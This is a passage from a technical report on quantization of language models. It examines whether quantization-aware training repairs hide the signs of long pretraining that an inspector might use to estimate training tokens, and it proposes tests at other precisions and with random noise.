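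But the gap grows far more slowly with training tokens than it does with PTQ, where ten times the tokens multiplies it by about 3.4. If the gap grows as D^0.161, ten times the tokens multiplies it by only about 1.45, so a measurement that is 45% too high makes the token estimate ten times too high. For the 595-million-parameter model with groups of 32 weights, the formula gives a weight-only error of 0.013 at 10 billion tokens and 0.019 at 100 billion. An inspector would have to detect a loss difference of only 0.006 between models that might also differ in data, optimizer and post-training.

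The learning rate seems to matter less here than it does for PTQ. In a test on a 145-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the W4A4 error varied by less than a tenth across an eightfold range of learning rates. But the test covered only one model at one token count, so longer runs may still have larger errors partly because they spend more steps at low learning rates.

A more serious limit is that Chen and colleagues applied QAT throughout training. Their 100-billion-token model therefore had ten times as much QAT as their 10-billion-token model, as well as ten times as much pretraining. A short repair uses about the same amount of QAT however long the model was pretrained. Their result shows that the error still grows when QAT is applied throughout training, but it doesn't give the size of the error after 5,000 steps of repair.

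*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* reports a similar pattern at even lower precision. It compares 16-bit models of 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters with versions trained using BitNet b1.58, which restricts weights to three values from the start of training. Early in training, the BitNet models matched the 16-bit ones or did slightly better, perhaps because the BitNet recipe uses a higher learning rate. The smaller BitNet model then began to fall behind, and the larger one fell behind later. The learning rate also changes during these runs, so the comparison supports the trend but doesn't isolate its cause.

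Even if QAT on every token can't remove the dependence on training length, a short repair still might. Training in full precision first and then with QAT gives better accuracy than using QAT from the start, and a repair follows the same order.

### QAT that begins from a finished model

Dremov, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) studied this order directly in *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*. They asked how a developer with a fixed number of tokens should divide them between ordinary training and QAT. They pretrained models of 86 to 759 million parameters for many lengths, lowered the learning rate to finish each one, and then started QAT from the finished checkpoint. They trained the smallest models on up to 1.4 trillion tokens in total, or about 16,000 per parameter. They fitted a formula to 757 QAT results at 1, 2, 4 and 6 bits, and checked it on a model with 2.2 billion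 parameters.

An earlier study had recommended spending about 10% of training on QAT. Dremov and colleagues found that the best share rises with the number of tokens per byte of the finished model, S = D / (N × B/8), where D here includes the QAT tokens and B is the bit width. Their simplest fit reduces to

best QAT share = exp(−6.73 / ln S)

At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte, so S is twice the number of tokens per parameter. The formula gives a best share of 16% at 20 tokens per parameter, 33% at 200 and 44% at 1,900, the ratio of Llama 3 8B. Its predictions differ from the best share found in the experiments by 9 percentage points on average.

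The best share of QAT could rise with longer training even if long-trained models were no harder to repair. The total number of tokens is fixed, so more QAT always means less ordinary training. Ordinary training brings smaller gains as it gets longer, so a longer run loses less by giving some of it up. Harder repair could also explain the rise, and that is how Dremov and colleagues motivate the study.

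Even when the best share is 44%, a much shorter repair can still work. At 4 bits, the share of training tokens spent on QAT makes little difference. The 2.2-billion-parameter model, trained on 49.3 billion tokens in total, reached a perplexity of 11.515 with either 10% or 26.7% QAT, and 11.545 with 41.7%. The share matters much more at 1 bit, where the same model had a perplexity of 13.50 with 10% QAT and 13.02 with 38%.

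A comparison with full-precision models says more about the remaining damage. Dremov and colleagues used their full formula to predict how long a QAT model with the best possible share could stay within 0.5% of the perplexity of a full-precision model trained on the same total number of tokens. At 4 bits, a model with 500 million parameters keeps up until 83.6 billion tokens, and one with 16 billion parameters until 2.8 trillion. Both limits are at about 170 tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens is far past that point, so the formula predicts that some damage would remain even after a long repair. At 6 bits, the predicted limit is above 100 trillion tokens for both sizes, and nothing measurable would be left. (The 16-billion-parameter figures go well beyond the sizes that they tested.)

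The same formula can give a rough answer for a short repair of fixed length:

L = 1.598 + 2477 / D^0.4089 + 57.64 / N^0.2148 + 0.4297 × 2^(−1.41B) + 1091 × 2^(−1.212B) / (N^0.4004 × Sq^0.076) + 138.8 × 2^(−0.0833B) / (N^0.2135 × Sf^0.4819 × Sq^0.1903)

Sq and Sf are the QAT tokens and the full-precision tokens per byte of the finished model. The last three terms are the penalty for QAT. The final one shrinks as full-precision training gets longer, but this doesn't by itself show that long-trained models are easier to repair. The relevant quantity is the difference in loss between the repaired model and the original, and the original's loss also falls with longer training. The formula covers both models, because Dremov and colleagues enter full-precision models as if they had 16 bits.

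For example, suppose a 759-million-parameter model gets a 4-bit repair of 5 billion tokens. After 50 billion tokens of pretraining, the formula predicts that the repaired model's loss will be 0.005 below the original's, because the repair also counts as extra training. After 500 billion tokens, it predicts a loss 0.023 above the original's. The remaining damage therefore grows with pretraining, but only by 0.028, and the formula's average error is about 0.02. This weakly suggests that a short repair leaves some trace of training length at the target precision, but not strongly enough to base an estimate on.

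Dremov and colleagues also tested a recipe that would leave the inspector with even less signal. They began QAT while the learning rate was still constant and lowered the rate during QAT, instead of finishing the full-precision model first. At 4 and 6 bits this improved every model they tried. In one 4-bit run of 281.9 billion tokens, perplexity fell from 11.07 to 11.02, a gain they equate to about 13% of the training tokens. A developer who trained this way would have no finished 16-bit original to withhold. And since the PTQ gap rises mostly while the learning rate falls, the usual sign of fragility might never develop in the same form, though they did not measure that.

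### Are long-trained models harder to fine-tune?

Quantization-aware fine-tuning is still fine-tuning, and separate evidence suggests that very long pretraining makes models respond badly to it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

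They call this catastrophic overtraining. To study the cause, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then either added random noise of a fixed size to the weights or fine-tuned them with a fixed learning rate. The damage from noise grew steadily with the length of pretraining, and so did the amount of pretrained knowledge lost in fine-tuning. Adding noise resembles plain rounding, so that experiment mostly repeats the PTQ result. The fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to a repair because it suggests that the training steps themselves might do more harm to a long-trained model. If so, the same repair could damage two models by different amounts, and the difference would be a sign of training length.

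There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to QAT. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on new tasks, whereas a repair like Gemma 3's trains the model to reproduce its own earlier predictions. Their mathematical account depends on that difference. In a simple linear network that learns one feature of its task after another, each newly learned feature adds roughly

(σft − σpre)²

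to the damage from fine-tuning, where σpre is the strength of that feature in the pretraining task and σft its strength in the fine-tuning task. If the two tasks are the same, the damage is zero. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect self-distillation to hurt long-trained models more, although QAT also adds rounding, which the linear model leaves out.

A developer can also reduce the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues found that this can somewhat reduce performance on the new task, because the weights move less. In QAT, a lower rate also makes latent weights take longer to cross their rounding thresholds, so a long-trained model might need more steps for the same repair, but Springer and colleagues did not test QAT.

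The effect may not apply to larger models either. Catastrophic overtraining did not appear in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens, which is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. The small models in the study all used a cosine schedule that lowers the learning rate to zero, so the learning rate may explain part of this trend too, as Rofin and colleagues have since argued.

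### The comparison that is still missing

The obvious experiment is to take checkpoints of one model at different training lengths, give each the same short QAT, and measure the gap again. A brief search found no published study that does this. Dremov and colleagues come closest, because they started QAT from finished checkpoints trained for many lengths. But they grouped results by total token count, with a different amount of QAT in each run, and compared the repaired models with full-precision models trained on the same total. They did not tabulate the gap after a fixed length of QAT or the loss of the latent weights.

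Released models can't easily supply the missing evidence. *EfficientQAT* (2024) reports results for one QAT method on both Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Llama 3 8B was trained on more than six times as many tokens per parameter as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. But the two families also differ in data, vocabulary and training recipe, any of which could also explain a larger remaining gap in one of them.

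A proper experiment would show how much an inspector could still learn from the gap after the repair. If the same repair removed half of the gap at every training length, a model trained on ten times the tokens would still have about 3.4 times the gap. An inspector who could repeat the developer's repair on reference models would lose little, and could still compare models with one another. If the repair instead slowed the gap's growth to about D^0.161, the factor would be only about 1.4, and ordinary differences between training recipes would hide a difference that small. The results of Chen and colleagues make the second outcome more plausible, but those results come from much longer QAT.

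The experiment would take little new compute. The Pythia checkpoints are public, and so are more than 1,500 versions that Ouyang and colleagues rounded for their PTQ study, so most of the measurements before repair already exist. The new work would be to run the same few hundred million tokens of QAT on perhaps a dozen checkpoints and record the loss of each original model, of the repaired model after rounding, and of its latent weights. Pythia alone would not be enough, because its learning rate falls as the token count rises. The experiment would also need a second series of checkpoints from a run with a constant learning rate, each given a cooldown of the same length before repair.

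## What rounding to other precisions reveals

QAT adapts a model to one target format, but an inspector who has the unrounded QAT weights can round them to any format. A model repaired for 4 bits might still be fragile at 3 bits, and the inspector could look for signs of long pretraining there. The repaired model might also do worse at 8 bits than at 4, which would be very odd for an ordinary model and would suggest that the developer had used QAT.

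### A law for rounding below the training precision

Kumar and colleagues trained many of their small models with weights rounded to between 3 and 12 bits, then rounded the finished models further and measured the extra damage. Models trained at lower precision lost less in this second rounding. Their extended law can be written as

δ = δ16 × (N / Neff)^γN × [1 − exp(−Cw × (Ptrain − Ppost))]

where δ16 is the gap that their earlier formula gives for a model trained at 16 bits, Ptrain is the number of bits during training, and Ppost is the number after the final rounding. The factor in square brackets is zero when the two precisions are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart. Its size depends on the constant Cw. Kumar and colleagues list fitted values for their other constants but not for this one, which they set to 1 only to illustrate the formula. The table therefore includes a lower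 and a higher value too.

| Bits removed after training | Factor if Cw = 0.5 | Factor if Cw = 1 | Factor if Cw = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With Cw = 1, a model trained at 4 bits and rounded to 3 would have 63% of the usual 3-bit gap. Rounding to two bits below the training precision would remove most of the protection, and four bits below would remove nearly all of it. Kumar and colleagues observed that the gap rises very quickly towards its usual size once the final precision drops below the training precision, which is evidence against a very small Cw.

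The Neff term instead widens the gap, because in this law a model trained at low precision behaves as if it had fewer parameters, and smaller models are more fragile. At 4 bits, Neff is about 78% of N (ignoring a small offset in the fit), which makes the gap about 9% larger. Together, the two effects leave about 69% of the usual 3-bit gap.

Even that reduction comes partly from the choice of baseline. Kumar and colleagues measure the gap from the loss at the end of training, which for a 4-bit run is the loss with 4-bit weights. Their earlier formula puts an ordinary model's 4-bit gap at about 18% of its 3-bit gap, so the step from 4 to 3 bits accounts for the other 82%. The 69% should therefore be compared with 82%. An inspector who used the rise in loss from 4 to 3 bits to estimate the number of training tokens would get about 70% of the true count. That error is much smaller than the one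 the inspector might make at the target precision, and the inspector wouldn't need the loss of the latent weights, which QAT may have changed.

None of the new factors depends on the number of training tokens. If the law held for repaired models, training on ten times as many tokens would still multiply the gap at 3 bits by about 3.2, even if a 4-bit repair had removed most of the difference at 4 bits.

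But the law comes from models that used the lower precision throughout pretraining. The law explains 90% of the variance in more than 1,000 measurements, all on models much smaller than those an inspector would care about. A short repair starts from a model that has already finished ordinary training, and it gives the weights far less time to adapt. The repaired model might keep more of its old fragility at 3 bits than the law predicts, or QAT might move its latent weights to values that work worse on every other grid.

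### Two image classifiers at five precisions

Wenshøj and colleagues measured both kinds of outcome in the two image classifiers from their oscillation experiments, ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) and Tiny ViT (5.5 million), both pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-10 with QAT at one precision, then rounded its latent weights to other precisions, using one scale per layer. The table shows average accuracy over five random seeds. Guessing would score 10%.

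| Network and training | Three values | 3 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | Unrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no QAT | 10.0% | 10.3% | 35.6% | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-18, 4-bit QAT | 10.1% | 82.1% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18, 3-bit QAT | 10.0% | 85.7% | 17.4% | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| ResNet-18, three-value QAT | 77.0% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Tiny ViT, no QAT | 9.4% | 11.6% | 21.6% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
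| Tiny ViT, 4-bit QAT | 11.1% | 59.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Tiny ViT, 3-bit QAT | 19.8% | 88.1% | 86.7% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Tiny ViT, three-value QAT | 73.5% | 11.5% | 11.1% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

Robustness from QAT can carry over to a precision that the training never simulated. 4-bit QAT raised accuracy at 3 bits from 11.6% to 59.9% for Tiny ViT and from 10.3% to 82.1% for ResNet-18, although the 3-bit grid step is more than twice as large. An inspector who tested one bit below the QAT target would therefore have found much less fragility than in the original network. The benefit was unreliable for Tiny ViT, where the standard deviation across seeds was 20 percentage points, and it disappeared in both networks when rounding left only three values.

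Some of this improvement may come from longer training rather than from QAT. Wenshøj and colleagues stopped each run when its accuracy stopped improving, so Tiny ViT trained for an average of 6 passes over the data without QAT and 57 with 4-bit QAT. For ResNet-18, the averages were 4 and 26. When they trained a slightly modified ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 without QAT, it still scored 77.8% at 3 bits, so not every ResNet-18 scores as low as the one in the table. They also report that robustness to other precisions improved late in training, sometimes well after accuracy at the target precision had levelled off. If a language model is repaired only until it works in the target format, the repair might carry over less to other precisions.

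The ResNet-18 with 3-bit QAT shows the opposite pattern, scoring 85.7% at 3 bits but only 17.4% at 4 bits, and 8 bits didn't help. Ordinary models almost never behave like this, because a finer grid brings the rounded weights closer to the trained weights. A large drop in accuracy at higher precision is therefore good evidence that the model trained with rounded weights, and the precision with the best score suggests the target format.

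The absence of such a fall is much weaker evidence. Both networks with 4-bit QAT did about as well at 8 bits as at 4, and Tiny ViT with 3-bit QAT lost only 1.4 points going from 3 bits to 4. The oscillation penalty, which trains the unrounded weights, also leaves no such sign. ResNet-18 with a 3-bit penalty improved with precision, scoring 84.9% at 3 bits, 87.6% at 4 and 87.9% at 8.

### Why a finer grid can be worse

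A model with three weights shows how this happens. Suppose the model's output is the sum of its weights, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Ordinary training has brought the weights to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, which add up to 1. On a grid of whole numbers, all three round to 0, so the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient is −1 for every weight, so a QAT update with a learning rate of 0.15 moves them to 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45. These round to 1, 0 and 0, so the output is 1, and training stops because the gradient is zero.

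| Weights | Loss with a grid step of 1 | Loss with a grid step of 0.25 | Unrounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After QAT: 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.101 |

On the finer grid, all three repaired weights round to 0.50 and the output is 1.5. The repair worked by pushing one weight across a whole-number rounding threshold, but it also pushed the other two in the same direction, leaving them just short of it. Their movement changes the output only under finer rounding. The same thing can happen in every layer of a real network.

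As in the earlier two-weight example, the gain comes from a better choice of grid values, not from lower curvature, and rounding to another format partly undoes it.

### Evidence from language models

The 4-bit Qwen run by Xu and colleagues ended with a loss of 3.23 with rounded weights and 3.47 without rounding, which implies the same reversal in a language model. Their 8-bit grid has a step about 18 times smaller than the 4-bit one, so rounding the repaired weights to 8 bits should give a loss close to 3.47. An inspector would then see the model get worse from 4 bits to 8. Their repair was cruder than the Gemma recipe because it used next-token prediction on ordinary text, without a teacher.

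In its *gemma 3 qat* collection, Google says its unrounded QAT weights can be quantized with "similar quality to half precision", but the 54% that Yvinec and Culliton reported applies only to Q4_0. Others have tried different formats, though not to study pretraining length.

Unsloth compressed the ordinary and QAT versions of Gemma 3 27B to a range of sizes and tested both on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Its method uses different numbers of bits per weight in different layers, so the table shows an average, calculated as the file size divided by 27 billion weights.

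| Format | Average bits per weight | Scores of the two versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_XL | 4.6 | 71.5% and 71.1% | 0.4 |
| Q3_K_XL | 3.8 | 70.9% and 69.5% | 1.4 |
| Q2_K_XL | 2.9 | 68.7% and 67.8% | 0.9 |
| IQ2_M | 2.7 | 66.5% and 64.5% | 2.0 |
| IQ2_XXS | 2.2 | 59.2% and 56.6% | 2.6 |
| IQ1_M | 1.9 | 48.1% and 47.2% | 0.9 |

The QAT version appears to have the lower score in each row. Whichever version did better, both lost 23 to 24 points from the largest format to the smallest. If 4-bit QAT had made the model less sensitive to rounding in general, the QAT version should have had a clear advantage at 2 or 3 bits. So Gemma 3 27B seems to have kept most of its sensitivity to rounding below 4 bits, unlike the image classifiers with 4-bit QAT.

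That is encouraging for an inspector, but the test has limits. MMLU scores are a crude substitute for loss, because a damaged model can predict text much less accurately and still choose the right answer. Unsloth also tested its own product, and its method is designed to protect the most sensitive layers, which could reduce any difference between the versions.

The scores above 4 bits do not show the reversal that Xu and colleagues found. Google's Q4_0 file of the QAT model scored 70.6%, slightly below Unsloth's 4.6-bit version. Repairs that use the original model as the teacher may do less damage to the unrounded model, or the reversal may be too small for a test like MMLU to detect.

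A smaller experiment points towards more carry-over. *Gemma-3 4B Instruct GGUF Models* rounded Google's 4-bit QAT file again, to a 3-bit format called Q3_K_L, and compared it with the ordinary 16-bit model rounded straight to that format. The QAT version had a perplexity of 4.10 and the ordinary version 4.56, a difference in loss of about 0.11. But the test used a single short stretch of text and did not measure either model before the final rounding, so QAT might simply have made the model better at predicting that text. The uploader drew no firm conclusion.

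Changing the scales can matter even when the number of bits and the group size stay the same. Unsloth found that simply converting Gemma 4's QAT weights to the Q4_0 format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, made them less accurate, because the program's grid did not line up with the one from training. For the 26B-A4B model, Unsloth's *Gemma 4 QAT* gives a top-1 accuracy of only 70.2% for the simple conversion. (This is presumably the share of positions at which the converted model ranks the same token first as the model it came from.)

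A made-up example shows how much error such a mismatch can add. Suppose QAT used a grid that puts a group's largest weight at 7, and the conversion uses one that puts it at 8. A weight at exactly 4 on the first grid is 4/7 of the largest weight, or about 4.57 steps on the second. It rounds to 5, which is 5/8 of the largest weight, so the conversion moves it by more than a third of a step on the original grid.

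The inspector could also keep the bit width fixed, vary the scale by small amounts and plot the loss. An ordinary model isn't fitted to any particular grid, so its loss should change smoothly. A model fitted closely to one grid should have a much lower loss at that grid's scale than at nearby scales. Like a fall in accuracy at higher precision, this dip in loss would suggest QAT but would not show how long the model was pretrained.

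### Training for several precisions at once

Developers often want one model that runs at several precisions, so they can serve both phones and data centres without repeating QAT for each. The best-known method, Matryoshka Quantization (Nair and colleagues, 2025), relies on how computers store whole numbers. As *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) explains, the first four bits of an 8-bit number form a 4-bit number, and the first two form a 2-bit number.

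The number 182, for example, is 10110110 in binary. Its first four bits, 1011, equal 11, and its first two, 10, equal 2. Scaling these back to 8 bits gives 11 × 16 = 176 and 2 × 64 = 128. One stored weight contains 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit approximations, and QAT trains the model to work with all three. A later method, MatGPTQ, searches for weights with the same nested structure without retraining the model.

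*Multi-Bitwidth Quantization* applies the idea to codebooks, which are lists whose entries are added together to form each weight vector. Using only the first few codebooks gives a smaller, less precise model.

Two other groups have trained language models this way. *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) describes a single QAT run on Mistral-7B that produced a model usable at 8, 4 and 2 bits. The model averaged 73.5% over a set of tests at 8 bits, 73.2% at 4 and 65.4% at 2. The 2-bit result was about level with Matryoshka Quantization and better than OmniQuant, which needs separate training for each precision. In *WinQ*, Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits together, using the same compute as training at one precision. Adding noise to the weights during training made the runs more stable and brought the results much closer to those of separate runs. They call these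 results preliminary.

If a developer used such a method, an inspector who checked 8, 4 and 2 bits would find the model repaired at each, so rounding one or two bits lower would no longer avoid the repair's effect. The inspector could still try an unusual bit width, a different grouping or a shifted scale, but a model trained on several grids may also be more robust to new ones.

The Mistral model's fall of 8 points between 8 and 2 bits shows that some damage can remain. It is unknown whether that damage would be greater after longer pretraining, and the Mistral-7B result is no help here because the model's developer has not disclosed the number of pretraining tokens.

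### Random noise and curvature

An inspector can avoid grids altogether by adding small random numbers to the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. If the noise is independent for each weight, with an average of zero and a variance of σ², the curvature calculation used earlier for rounding gives an average rise of

(σ² / 2) × Tr(H)

Independent errors from rounding to a grid with spacing s have a variance of s²/12. If the inspector adds random noise with standard deviation σ = s/√12, or about 0.29s, the noise should therefore do the same average damage as rounding an ordinary model to that grid. QAT can't arrange the weights to suit this noise, because the inspector draws it at random after training.

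In the three-weight model, Tr(H) is 3. With a grid step of 1, σ² is 1/12, and noise raises the loss by 0.125 on average both before and after QAT. Rounding to whole numbers raises the loss by 0.5 before QAT and does not raise it afterwards. The noise test shows that the two versions are equally sensitive, although the model looks perfectly robust after QAT if it is tested only by rounding.

The noise has to be proportional to the weights. For example, a model might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, with a target of 1 and the loss ½(ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give identical outputs, but Tr(H), which here is a² + b², is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second. Noise of one fixed size would make the second model look about fifty times as fragile. If each weight's noise is proportional to its size, as the grid step would be, both models have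 the same average rise in loss for small noise. An inspector should therefore scale the noise separately for each group of weights, especially since QAT may change the weights' range.

A noise test also works on packed low-bit weights, which always have zero gap in their own format because they are already rounded. The inspector can add noise to the dequantized weights and compare the loss before and after. For unrounded QAT weights, the inspector can add noise to either the latent weights or their rounded values, and the results may differ greatly. The rounded values are the better choice when QAT has damaged the latent model.

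Whether such a test would recover the lost signal depends on whether QAT itself lowers the curvature, and there is little evidence about this. Xu and colleagues found that their 2-bit model was flatter around the rounded weights than around the latent ones, but they measured only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in a single run. Both sets of weights also came from after QAT, so the result does not show how the curvature around either compares with that of the original model.

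Random noise measures the sum of the eigenvalues (the trace), not the largest one. Suppose a model has one eigenvalue of 100 and a million of 0.01, so the trace is 10,100. If QAT cut the largest to 10, the sharpest direction would become ten times flatter, but the trace would fall by less than 1%. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that sharpness is a worst-case measure, and they only conjecture that average sensitivity rises with it.

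Negative eigenvalues were about as common as positive ones in the *WinQ* experiments. Because the trace sums all the eigenvalues, large ones of opposite sign could cancel, and noise might then barely change the loss on average. An inspector would need to check how much the loss varies between random draws, or estimate more of the eigenvalues, before treating a small average rise as evidence of a flat region.

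Even if the repair had no effect on a noise test, the test would not directly measure the number of training tokens, because sensitivity to noise also rises when the learning rate falls. At most, the test could recover the evidence that existed before QAT.

### What remains untested in overtrained models

No published study appears to have measured sensitivity to noise, or the trace of the Hessian, before and after a short QAT repair of heavily pretrained language models. Google's Gemma 3 releases would be a good place to start, because they include both an ordinary model and unrounded QAT weights at each of four sizes. Anyone with enough memory could add the same noise to both versions and compare how much the loss rises, without training anything.

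This would show whether Google's repair made the models less sensitive in general. It would not isolate the effect of pretraining length, because the four models differ in both size and number of training tokens. Isolating that effect would require running the checkpoint experiment proposed earlier and measuring each repaired model at 3 bits and with noise, as well as at the 4-bit target. If the longer-trained checkpoints remained more fragile in the 3-bit and noise tests, the 4-bit repair would hide much less of the effect of pretraining length than the 4-bit measurement alone suggests.

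## What traces the repair leaves in the weights

A small quantization gap is hard to interpret unless the inspector knows whether the model has gone through QAT. A model that does worse at 8 bits than at 4 almost certainly has, but many repaired models don't behave this way. The weights may contain a more direct sign. Ordinary training takes no account of the rounding grid, whereas QAT pushes some latent weights towards rounding thresholds, where they cross back and forth. If many weights are still close to a threshold when training stops, an inspector with the unrounded QAT weights can find them there. (Packed low-bit files no longer contain this information.)

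### How ordinary weights sit on the grid

The inspector can plot a histogram of θ, each weight's position in its cell. This position runs from −1/2 to 1/2, with the grid value at the centre and the thresholds at the ends. If the histogram is even, 10% of the weights lie within 0.05 of an end. If 5% of a model's weights gathered at the thresholds and the rest stayed evenly spread, that share would rise to 14.5%.

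An ordinary model's histogram is nearly even at 3 bits and above, although the weights are not evenly distributed. Within a layer, they roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so in cells on either side of zero, more weights fall in the half nearer zero. This is the left half for cells to the right of zero and the right half for cells to the left, and the imbalances cancel when the histogram adds all the cells together.

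A short calculation shows how nearly they cancel. Let λ be the standard deviation of the weights, measured in grid steps. We can write the histogram as a flat line plus a series of waves:

density(θ) = 1 + 2a₁ cos(2πθ) + 2a₂ cos(4πθ) + …

Here a₁ is the average of cos(2πθ) over all the weights, a₂ is the average of cos(4πθ), and so on. A weight's θ differs from w/s only by a whole number, which doesn't change the cosine, so a₁ is also the average of cos(2πw/s). For a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard result puts this average at exp(−2π²λ²). The later waves shrink much faster, which leaves

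unevenness ≈ 2 exp(−2π²λ²)

With λ = 0.5, this is 2 × e^(−4.93), or about 0.014, so the histogram is 1.4% too high at the centre and 1.4% too low at the thresholds. With λ = 1, it is about 5 × 10^(−9). When the grid step is no larger than the weights' standard deviation, a normal distribution leaves practically no pattern.

Real formats are mostly in this range. Xu and colleagues fitted λ = 0.25 to Qwen-2.5-0.5B at 2 bits, with one scale for each row of a weight matrix. For the same weights, λ rises to 0.75 at 3 bits and 1.75 at 4 bits because the grid is finer. Using a separate scale for each smaller group of weights raises λ further. In a group of 32 normally distributed weights, the one furthest from zero is typically about 2.3 standard deviations away, and if it is mapped to 7, λ is about 3. The measured histograms for the pretrained Qwen model were close to even at 3, 4 and 8 bits.

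The 2-bit format is an exception because it has only three values. The zero cell is the only one with a threshold on both sides, so no other cell can cancel its slope. With λ = 0.25, the bell curve is 14% as high at the thresholds as at the centre. Every ordinary 2-bit model therefore has an uneven histogram.

The argument also depends on the shape of the distribution. Xu and colleagues prove that, for other shapes as well, the density can differ from 1 by at most s times the total variation of the weights' distribution. For a single-peaked curve, the total variation is twice the height of the peak, so the limit for a normal distribution is about 0.8/λ. At λ = 1, that allows an unevenness of 80%, while the actual unevenness is five parts in a billion. The general guarantee is therefore weak, and an unusual distribution can produce an uneven histogram without QAT. For example, if a developer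 has pruned a model by setting many weights to exactly zero, those weights form a spike at θ = 0.

### Where researchers have found clustering

The clearest examples come from image models. After training MobileNetV2 with 3-bit weights on ImageNet, Nagel and colleagues found a large fraction of the latent weights in one layer right at the thresholds, even though the network had supposedly converged. Wenshøj and colleagues saw the same in the first layer of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with 3-bit QAT. In *Reducing the Side-Effects of Oscillations in Training of Quantized YOLO Networks*, Gupta and Asthana (2023) studied YOLO5-n, a small network that locates objects in images. At 4 bits, the weight distribution of its fifth convolutional layer peaked at the thresholds instead of at the grid values.

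Xu and colleagues got a different result for the language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They measured how uneven the histogram was during 8,000 steps of QAT, and the unevenness changed only modestly after an initial adjustment. Bit width mattered more than training, with the histogram least even at 2 bits and close to even at 4 and 8 bits. Someone looking for clusters of weights at the thresholds might find none in this model, even though QAT clearly improved it at 4 bits.

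However, weights can also cluster in language models. In *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, Yang and Aamodt (2026) pretrained a 95-million-parameter Llama model with 2-bit weights and activations. After 3 billion tokens, the weight distribution had spikes near the rounding thresholds with each of the three rounding methods they tried. In *Tequila*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) started from finished models, as a repair does. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, restricting each weight to one of three values, and report that many weights became trapped at the edge of the range that rounds to zero.

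| Network | Format | Training with rounding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3 bits | 20 passes over ImageNet | Strong clustering in the layer shown |
| ResNet-18 | 3 bits | 50 passes, from scratch | Clustering in the first layer |
| YOLO5-n | 4 bits | More than 15,000 updates | Peaks at the thresholds in the layer shown |
| Llama, 95 million parameters | 2 bits | 3 billion tokens, from scratch | Spikes near the thresholds |
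| Llama 3.2, 1 and 3 billion parameters | Three values | 10 billion tokens, after pretraining | Many weights at the edge of the zero cell |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2, 4 and 8 bits | 4 million tokens, after pretraining | Modest change |

The experiments differ in too many ways for the table to establish a cause. The image results also come from single layers, which the researchers may have chosen for showing the effect well, whereas Xu and colleagues pooled all the linear layers.

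### Why a short repair may leave little clustering

If weights start out evenly distributed within their cells and move by amounts unrelated to their starting positions, they stay evenly distributed however far they move, because weights from neighboring cells replace, on average, those that leave. QAT makes the histogram uneven only to the extent that its effect on a weight depends on the weight's position in its cell.

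*ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared weights before and after quantization-aware fine-tuning, dividing the sum of the absolute changes by the sum of the absolute original weights. The change was 10% to 20% at 3 and 4 bits and about 40% at 2 bits and below. In a normal distribution, the average absolute weight is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.4 grid steps at λ = 1.75. A change of 10% to 20% would therefore move weights by an average of about 0.14 to 0.28 of a step, though this is only a rough guide because it combines figures from different models. That is enough to change the position of most weights, but the histogram doesn't necessarily change too.

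Xu and colleagues' run was also short, and its learning rate fell to a tenth of its starting value over the first half. Huang and colleagues trained on about 2,400 times as many tokens at a constant learning rate, so their weights had far more opportunity to collect at a threshold.

Huang and colleagues also set their thresholds where the weights are more densely distributed. Their thresholds are at half the average absolute weight, or about 0.4 standard deviations from zero if the weights are normally distributed. Roughly 31% of the weights then round to zero, and many others start just outside the threshold. Xu and colleagues used a 2-bit grid with thresholds at half the largest weight in the row, about 2 standard deviations from zero by their fit. About 95% of the weights then round to zero, and few start near a threshold.

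The number of weights that share a scale may also matter. Gupta and Asthana left the weights and activations nearest to a threshold unrounded in their finished networks. This raised YOLO5-n's detection score from 20.6 to 21.2 at 4 bits and from 15.2 to 16.2 at 3 bits, compared with 28.0 at full precision. So the latent values near the thresholds were at least as good as the rounded ones. Gupta and Asthana conclude that a single scale for a whole layer can't suit every weight, and that some weights hover at a threshold because neither neighbouring grid value is right for them. Language models usually have a scale for each row or small group of weights, which should reduce this problem.

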